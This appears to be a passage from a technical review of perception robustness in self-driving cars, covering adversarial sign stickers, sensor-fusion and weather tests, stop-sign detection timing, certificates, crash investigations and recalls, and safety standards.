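In 2025, another team reported the first large-scale test of published traffic-sign attacks against commercial systems. Some of these attacks hide a real sign from the car, and others make it recognise a sign that isn't there. A few worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not generalise to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

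Attackers usually design a sticker on a research network, where they can calculate how each pixel affects the output. They may then use it against a different model, which Yan and Yin call a black-box transfer attack. A car's network is trained on different data and receives images from a different camera, so a sticker that exploits a weakness in the research network may have no effect on the car.

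The 2025 team identified commercial systems' memory of signs as another likely reason. Once such a system has recognised a sign, it commonly remembers where the sign is until the car has driven past, even if later frames don't show it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work during the whole approach.

Suppose a sign is readable from 60 m and a car approaches at 15 m/s, so its camera records 40 frames at ten frames a second. If the frames were independent, a sticker that hides the sign in 95% of frames in a laboratory test would have only a 13% chance (0.95^40) of hiding it in all 40. Remembering signs between frames therefore helps the car against such stickers, but makes it more vulnerable to fake signs. Under the same assumption, a fake that fools the network in only 5% of frames has an 87% chance of fooling it at least once, and the car may then remember a sign that never existed.

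If the car must instead recognise a sign in three consecutive frames before storing it, the hiding attack succeeds more than 99% of the time and the fake sign less than 1%. Real frames are not independent, since neighbouring ones look alike, but the example shows that the success rate per frame is a poor guide to what the car will do. Testers also need to know the car's rules for storing and deleting signs, which manufacturers rarely publish.

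Patch certificates could cover some of these attacks. A method such as PatchCleanser could protect against a small sticker on a sign, if the car runs that method and the sticker is no larger than it assumes. It does not cover faint changes across the whole face of a sign, because masks that hid all the changes would hide the whole sign. Patch certificates also do not cover fake signs, because a guarantee that a stop sign keeps its label does not prevent the car from recognising a sign on an empty wall.

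### Blurred cameras and false radar points

Certified tests of camera and LiDAR fusion gave mixed results on whether a second sensor helps when something disturbs the first, and experiments with radar are less encouraging. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five networks that combine camera images with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in 3D, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image.

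The tests altered nuScenes recordings by computer, one sensor at a time. There were eight camera perturbations:

- three ordinary blurs, similar to the effect of dirt on the lens
- four motion blurs, which an attacker can cause by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound
- a distortion like that of an extra lens in front of the camera

The three radar perturbations gave points the wrong distance, removed points or added false ones. The table shows the relative change in average precision for the detectors, where a negative figure is worse, and in average error for the distance networks, where a positive figure is worse. It covers five of the eleven perturbations, each at its strongest setting.

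| Network | Vertical motion blur | Extra lens | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false radar points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −25% | −26% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (detection) | −25% | −23% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (distance) | +175% | +111% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +412% | +280% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (distance) | +333% | +76% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

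The difference between the sensors is large for every network, although the two kinds of perturbation have no common scale. The strongest motion blur smears each point over 80 pixels. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 40 m away is about 43 pixels high, so this blur would leave little of the pedestrian's shape.

For the detectors, a loss of 25% probably understates the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera, one of six on a nuScenes car. At the strongest setting, seven of the eight camera perturbations reduced RADIANT's average precision from 0.363 to between 0.270 and 0.272. The most likely explanation for such similar scores is that they came from the other five cameras and the detector found almost nothing in the front view, which would be close to a total failure for a car driving forwards.

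This also affects their conclusion that moderate attacks do almost as much damage as strong ones. With vertical blur, RADIANT scored 0.290 at the lowest setting and 0.272 at both higher ones. The score had already reached its floor at 0.272, so the two higher settings are hard to compare.

The paper highlights a 251% rise in distance error at the lowest setting of vertical blur, but that figure matches only the result for Cam&mmWave. The same blur raised the error by 104% for DORN and 48% for the better of two RC-PDA versions, which are still serious increases.

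A detector that loses only 3% of its score when 70% of the radar points disappear was not using the radar much, so the small effect of the radar perturbations is not evidence of robustness. Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a candidate. This removes many false points, but when blur hides a pedestrian from the camera, the radar points from that pedestrian may match no candidate, and the network discards them too.

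They suggest that a car compare its camera and radar and rely less on the one that seems wrong. One possible measure is the difference between the two distance estimates divided by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera puts another vehicle at 40 m with an uncertainty of 2 m and the radar puts it at 25 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, the ratio is 15/2.5 = 6, which indicates a clear conflict. If the camera network overstates its uncertainty as 14.5 m, the ratio falls to 1 and the conflict looks like ordinary noise. The check therefore needs calibrated uncertainties. The ratio also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so they propose comparing both with a forecast from earlier frames. They have not yet tested any of this.

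Current certificates do not cover these perturbations. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.58 cannot cover a change of one grey level in every pixel of a camera image, and heavy blur changes many pixels by much more. A radar point 20 m away that shifts by half its distance moves 10 m, which is also far outside that radius. Adding or removing points changes the number of inputs, so a ball around the original coordinates does not describe the change. A verifier could in principle treat blur strength as a single variable, as it can with blends of clear and foggy images, but nobody seems to have done this for camera-radar fusion.

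### Detectors trained on clear days

Bad weather can impair object detection as much as an attack can. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on real photographs from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

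The table shows how far average precision fell compared with clear BDD100K images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "All" is the average over cars, buses, trucks and people.

| Detector | Fog, all | Fog, people | Rain, all | Rain, people | Snow, all | Snow, people | Night, all | Night, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 13% | 29% | 27% | 24% | 9% | 58% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 10% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% | 53% | 35% |
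| YOLO11m | 0% | 10% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 10% | 54% | 35% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 9% | 19% | 21% | 16% | 4% | 50% | 37% |
| DETR | 3% | 11% | 35% | 27% | 24% | 1% | 63% | 49% |

Every detector performed worst in darkness. The night figures for people are probably the most useful, because the test images contain 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The average weights each class equally, so the 22 trucks affect it as much as the 829 people.

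The formula records any improvement as zero, so the zeros for fog do not show that fog is harmless. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than on clear days, but the foggy images come from a different dataset, with different streets and cameras, and some may be easier. For the same reason, the other drops do not measure the effect of weather alone. Testing on clear images from ACDC would help separate the effect of weather from that of the dataset.

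Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust detector because it kept 80% of its clear-weather score on average, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m still scored higher in bad conditions, 0.51 to 0.45, and that matters more to a planner than how much the score fell. DETR's low rank is weak evidence against its design. It scored only 0.28 on clear days, less than half of YOLO11m's score, which suggests that the shared training settings did not suit it.

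On clear days, YOLO11m found 55% of people, and 75% of the boxes it labelled as people were correct. At night, it found only 36% of people, though 74% of those boxes were still correct. A planner would therefore receive boxes that were almost as reliable at night, but with no box for 64% of people, up from 45% on clear days.

Its calibration even improved slightly at night, when the expected calibration error over all four classes was 1.4%, compared with 2.1% on clear days. This measure ignores objects that the detector doesn't draw a box around, so a planner that slowed down only when the detector's scores became unreliable would get no warning of the missed people. Faster R-CNN and DETR were much worse calibrated in all conditions, with errors of 26% and 58% at night.

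A pixel-change certificate cannot cover this test because it applies only to altered copies of a given image, and the day and night photographs show different streets. The blends of simulated day and night images come closer, but they require both versions of the same scene. Conformal risk control could limit misses at night, but only if engineers calibrate it on night images.

### When detection comes too late

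A detector may recognise a stop sign too late for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured this with five detectors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. Their stopping calculation is similar to the earlier one, with a braking rate that depends on the friction f between tyre and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a reaction time of 1 s, the stopping distance is about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on a wet road (f = 0.25).

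At each distance from the sign, each of the five detectors outputs a probability that a stop sign is present, and the method replaces values below 0.20 with zero. The average of the five values must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance, and must not fall below 0.75 after that. The standard deviation measures how much the detectors disagree.

Vassilev and colleagues ran 972 simulated scenarios in CARLA, combining weather, sun position and objects that hid the sign, and then 1,056 harsher ones. Many went well. In the cases they describe in detail, which they chose to illustrate failures, the sign was often recognised far too late:

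- In clear weather with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, the average was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 m.
- At night in rain with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 and reached 0.75 at about 12.55 m.
- In clear weather with the sign's colour, contrast and texture altered, it was 0.65 at 34.55 m, 0.15 at 31.55 m and 0.40 at the stopping distance.

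At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 m during a reaction time of 1 s, so in the first case it would reach the sign before it began to slow down. To stop in 13.55 m under the same assumptions, it would have to approach at no more than about 31 km/h. Engineers could use results like this to set a speed limit for places where parked vehicles hide signs.

The rainy cases are worse than the published comparison suggests, because the simulations used a dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 m throughout. On a wet road, the car would need to recognise the sign from about 51 m away.

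The threshold of 0.75 for the five detectors' average score is also strict when one detector misses the sign completely, because the other four must then average 0.94. Four detectors at 0.9 and one at zero would fail, although a planner might reasonably stop on that evidence. The detectors' scores may also not be comparable, since a 0.7 from one could be as reliable as a 0.9 from another.

Disagreement among detectors is an incomplete warning signal because they can all miss the same sign. If two detectors give a sign a score of 0.9 and three give it zero, the standard deviation is 0.44, which a monitor could easily notice. If all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero, the same as if all five were certain it was there. This happened in a test with a real car at 25 mph, when a person partly blocked the sign. All five detectors gave almost zero at the stopping distance of 19 m, and the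 average passed 0.75 only at about 13 m. Vassilev and colleagues rightly treat low disagreement with a low average as a sign of failure. But both values are also low on an empty road, so the car cannot use them to tell whether it has missed a sign.

Patch certificates could cover some of the objects in this study, such as a pole, a pedestrian or a printed patch that hides a small part of the sign, but an ambulance may hide too much. They don't cover fog, darkness or changes to the whole face of the sign, which also far exceed the small pixel changes that norm-ball certificates usually cover.

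### What a failed attack leaves open

Even if none of these attacks had worked, the systems would still have no guarantee of robustness. Many attacks on images start from the original image and search by following the slope of the network's score. Yan and Yin describe the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by the same amount in whichever direction seems most harmful at the original image.

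Suppose a single number x can vary from −1 to 1 around a starting value of 0, where the correct label leads by 0.5. The lead shrinks slowly to 0.4 as x increases to 1. As x decreases, the lead first grows to 0.54 at x = −0.4, then drops steeply to −0.06 at x = −1. An attack that starts at 0 and follows the slope will increase x, because that shrinks the lead, and will fail to change the label. A sound verifier would not certify this network, because the label changes at x = −1. Attacks with more steps and several starting points would probably find the failure here, but no search can try every combination of values in an image with millions of them.

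Repeating a physical test also gives only limited reassurance. If a sticker fails in all 30 independent drives past a sign, the testers can be 95% confident that it works less than 10% of the time under those conditions. The result doesn't cover other conditions or other stickers an attacker could print.

A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. Yan and Yin give a theorem that the radius from randomized smoothing is the largest that the measured probabilities can justify. For any larger change, some network with the same probabilities would give a different answer. The car's network may not be that one, so a blur outside the radius could be harmless.

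### From a wrong output to a collision

A successful attack on a detector also does not always cause a crash. The car in the earlier example travels at 15 m/s and needs 26.25 m to stop. If an attack hides a stationary pedestrian for 0.6 s when she is 40 m ahead, the car travels 9 m and still has 31 m in which to stop. If the same attack begins at 30 m, only 21 m remain when she reappears, and a car that brakes only then would hit her at about 7.9 m/s. The detector makes the same error in both cases, with the same effect on its average precision.

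A tracker could prevent the second collision if it had already found her and kept her position for 0.6 s. Memory could also help with signs. In another real test by Vassilev and colleagues, at 10 mph, the average probability stayed mostly above 0.75 between 28 and 12 m from the sign, then fell to 0.15 at about 10 m. A car that remembered the sign's position would not have lost the sign when the probability fell. In the 25 mph test, the detector found the sign too late for memory to help. A map could still have supplied the sign, unless roadworkers had put it up that morning.

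Other sensors help only if the software uses their evidence. The camera-radar networks failed when the camera did, even though they also had radar. A separate LiDAR checker might have stopped the car for a pedestrian hidden by the blur, but it would not have read a stop sign. Missing the sign would lead to a crash only if somebody was crossing.

None of these experiments measured crashes. The camera-radar and weather tests used recordings and photographs, so the networks' errors could not affect later sensor input. In the simulated stop-sign tests, the car drove at a constant speed whatever the detectors reported, and a person controlled the real car. The results show that perception can fail under these conditions, but not how often a complete self-driving car would fail.

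Crash rates could also be higher than a detector's scores suggest, because small errors can build up once a network steers the car. Testers could separate perception failures from planner or brake failures by letting a whole car drive under attack, then repeating the failed runs with the true positions, as in the earlier taxiing tests.

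## Recalls, crash investigations and safety standards

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct the perception system's output before a crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did this in unusual detail after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at night at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 m away and needed about 43 m to stop, under the braking assumptions used earlier.

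The table shows what the software made of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
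| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it usually treated her as stationary. Once a label had lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would continue along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles there normally do. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB says the design did not consider jaywalkers, although it also says, in a more detailed description, that the software could predict a crossing for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

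The pedestrian's measured positions alone could probably have revealed the danger. Suppose she walked at 1.4 m/s and each measured position was within 0.3 m of the true one. Two positions a second apart would put her speed across the road between 0.8 and 2.0 m/s, however the software classified her. That range rules out a stationary object, but only if the software keeps the first position long enough to compare it with the second.

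A conformal set of classes might have helped too, by keeping "pedestrian" among the possible labels, but it could have omitted the right label for her if the calibration data contained few people pushing bicycles. A robustness certificate would have been even less useful, since "bicycle" could have been certified as a stable answer. The main perception problem was an unfamiliar scene rather than a small perturbation or a missed object, and the rule for discarding her tracking history made it much worse.

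### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

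Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking within these limits when the delay began, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that moment, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph.

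Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These results support using an independent monitor, though Volvo's system depended on recognising the pedestrian and was not formally verified.

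The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber later changed its software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

### Waymo cars that saw the hazard and continued

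Recent recalls of Waymo's driverless taxis mostly concern what the car did after it detected something. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes manufacturers' recall reports. One of these, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers an empty Waymo that reached a flooded road in April 2026, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall affected 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

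This looks like a wrong decision, although the word "potentially" suggests the car may have estimated the depth poorly. A calibrated probability could have helped if the planner had used it sensibly. If driving into deep water is as bad as 50 unnecessary stops, the car should stop, not just slow down, whenever the probability that the road is impassable exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Checking calibration at such low probabilities would take many labelled examples of flooded roads, which are rare.

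As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive during flood risk, but this did not solve the problem. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company paused service in six cities after videos showed two more cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The article also says the first car entered the water at roughly 40 mph, but the recall report gives 40 mph as the speed limit and says the car had slowed down.

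The school-bus recall also involves cars that responded correctly at first. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. In an email to Waymo, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited a letter documenting 19 incidents in Austin.

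The cars had begun to yield, so they probably detected the bus, but they could then have lost track of the lights or the stop arm. In that case, a conformal set containing both "flashing" and "off" would have been a reason for the planner to keep waiting. If the planner received the correct light state and drove on anyway, a perception bound would have changed nothing.

People can also introduce perception errors. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, describes a car that stopped behind a bus in January 2026 and continued after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. A bound on the network's errors does not cover the worker's answer. The NTSB opened its own investigation into the Austin incidents.

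NHTSA is now checking whether the software update worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency opened the query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, and that most reported incidents happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The update did not eliminate the violations, but it may have made them rarer. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported in 2025, the fleet would have driven about 100 million miles between the update and the query, as many as in its whole history up to July 2025. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026.

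A third recall report explicitly lists a perception failure as a possible cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A conformal guarantee on recognising construction zones could address the second cause but not the first. It would need calibration data from many different zones, because cones and closed ramps can be arranged in many ways.

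### The child behind the parked SUV

In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) says the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. Head Topics gives the car's speed as around 17 mph (27 km/h).

The available description does not establish a detection error, because the SUV may have hidden the child from the sensors. Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 17 mph needs 8.6 m to stop. To stop for a child who appears 5 m ahead, it would have to approach at no more than 12 mph. The planner therefore needs bounds on where a hidden child could be and how fast she could emerge, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school during drop-off.

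### Avride's lane changes

The record of Avride, whose cars Uber offers in Texas, is harder to interpret. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

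NHTSA said the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Assertiveness suggests a planning problem, but a car can also move into an occupied lane because its perception system missed the other vehicle or misjudged its speed. Collisions with stationary objects could also come from either planning or perception. If an object's bounding box is 30 cm too narrow, the planner could calculate that the car has room to pass when it doesn't, and a conformal margin on the box's edges could prevent that. If the box was accurate and the planner left too little clearance, improving the box would not prevent the collision.

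Avride could separate these explanations by replaying each crash with the true object positions, as in the taxiing tests. *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* quotes the company as saying that most cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events.

In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles. The Machine Record reports that the old software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. That description fits the lane-change crashes well but does not explain why cars hit stationary objects.

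### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, is the clearest recent case of missed objects. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency found that FSD failed to recognise that glare or airborne particles had impaired its view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

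Tesla estimated that a newer system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA warned that limitations in Tesla's data and labels could have led to under-reporting. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

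The analysis was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the accuracy of its speed measurements. It also asks how often the visibility monitor misses poor conditions and what confidence threshold triggers a warning. Tesla had until 12 August to reply and could ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential.

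An engineer would need these numbers for a perception contract. If a car can reliably detect a stationary vehicle at 90 m, it can travel at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h) and still stop. If fog reduces that distance to 40 m, the limit falls to 19 m/s (69 km/h). The contract needs to specify a distance within which misses are rare enough, along with the probability of a miss and the conditions that apply. A maximum detection distance would not be enough, because a system might detect some vehicles at 90 m and miss others at 30 m.

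A similar calculation gives the latest time for a warning. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react at 30 m/s, then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 120 m to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed.

Conformal risk control with a separate threshold for fog could limit missed vehicles in fog, but only if the car recognised the fog, which NHTSA doubts. If the visibility monitor fails to detect fog, the car will keep using the threshold for clear weather.

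### Why a low crash rate cannot settle the question

None of these failures closely resembles the small pixel changes studied in most robustness research. They are also rare relative to the distances fleets drive, so a company can have serious gaps in its perception or planning and still have a good safety record.

Head Topics reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but does not give the method. Such a comparison normally divides the fleet's crashes by its mileage and compares the result with an estimated human rate for similar roads. The result depends on whether the two rates cover the same kinds of crashes and similar places. Police records, for instance, omit many minor crashes by human drivers that a robotaxi company would have to report if its own cars were involved.

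Even with a fair comparison, serious crashes are so few that the estimated reduction is imprecise. Suppose human drivers would have 20 in 100 million miles and the fleet has one over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. If the crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fleet's expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The true reduction could therefore be as small as 72%, still a large improvement.

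Suppose the fleet meets an impassable flood once every 10 million miles and drives into the water every time. That gives ten failures in 100 million miles. If one of them causes a serious injury, the fleet has two serious crashes instead of one, which is still 90% below the human figure. Passing a stopped school bus may not affect the average at all, since Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from that problem.

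One crash also does not disprove a 99.9% coverage guarantee, or a certificate whose perturbation set excludes the scene. To test a bound on a rare failure, engineers need to count the relevant encounters. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in the company's records involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Those trips were weak evidence of how the cars would respond to a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, because few of them are likely to have included that situation.

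### What safety standards ask for

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that NHTSA's guidance provided no way to evaluate an automated driving system. International standards are more structured, but they mainly specify what developers must analyse and justify.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The Uber crash fits this description because the driving system reported no sensor or system failures. Developers following the standard identify conditions that can trigger unsafe behaviour, such as glare or an unusual road user, and look for hazardous scenarios they do not yet know about. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends this reasoning to training data, model performance and monitoring after release. Robustness and uncertainty matter here because developers have to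 explain how the network could fail and what limits the consequences.

UL 4600 is built around a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a particular technology or method of proof. A conformal guarantee or a robustness certificate could serve as evidence under any of these three documents, but none of them has a general requirement for a formal certificate for a neural network. A developer who used either would still have to show that its assumptions hold on the roads where the car drives.

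UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closer to a measurable perception requirement. It requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users. This distance must be at least 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h, and longer for higher speeds. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car at 60 km/h needs about 31 m to stop, so the rule leaves some margin. Testers check the declared distance, and the system must also respond when weather reduces it. The rule links perception to speed much as a perception contract does, but passing a test with selected targets does not bound the chance that the system will miss a different pedestrian.
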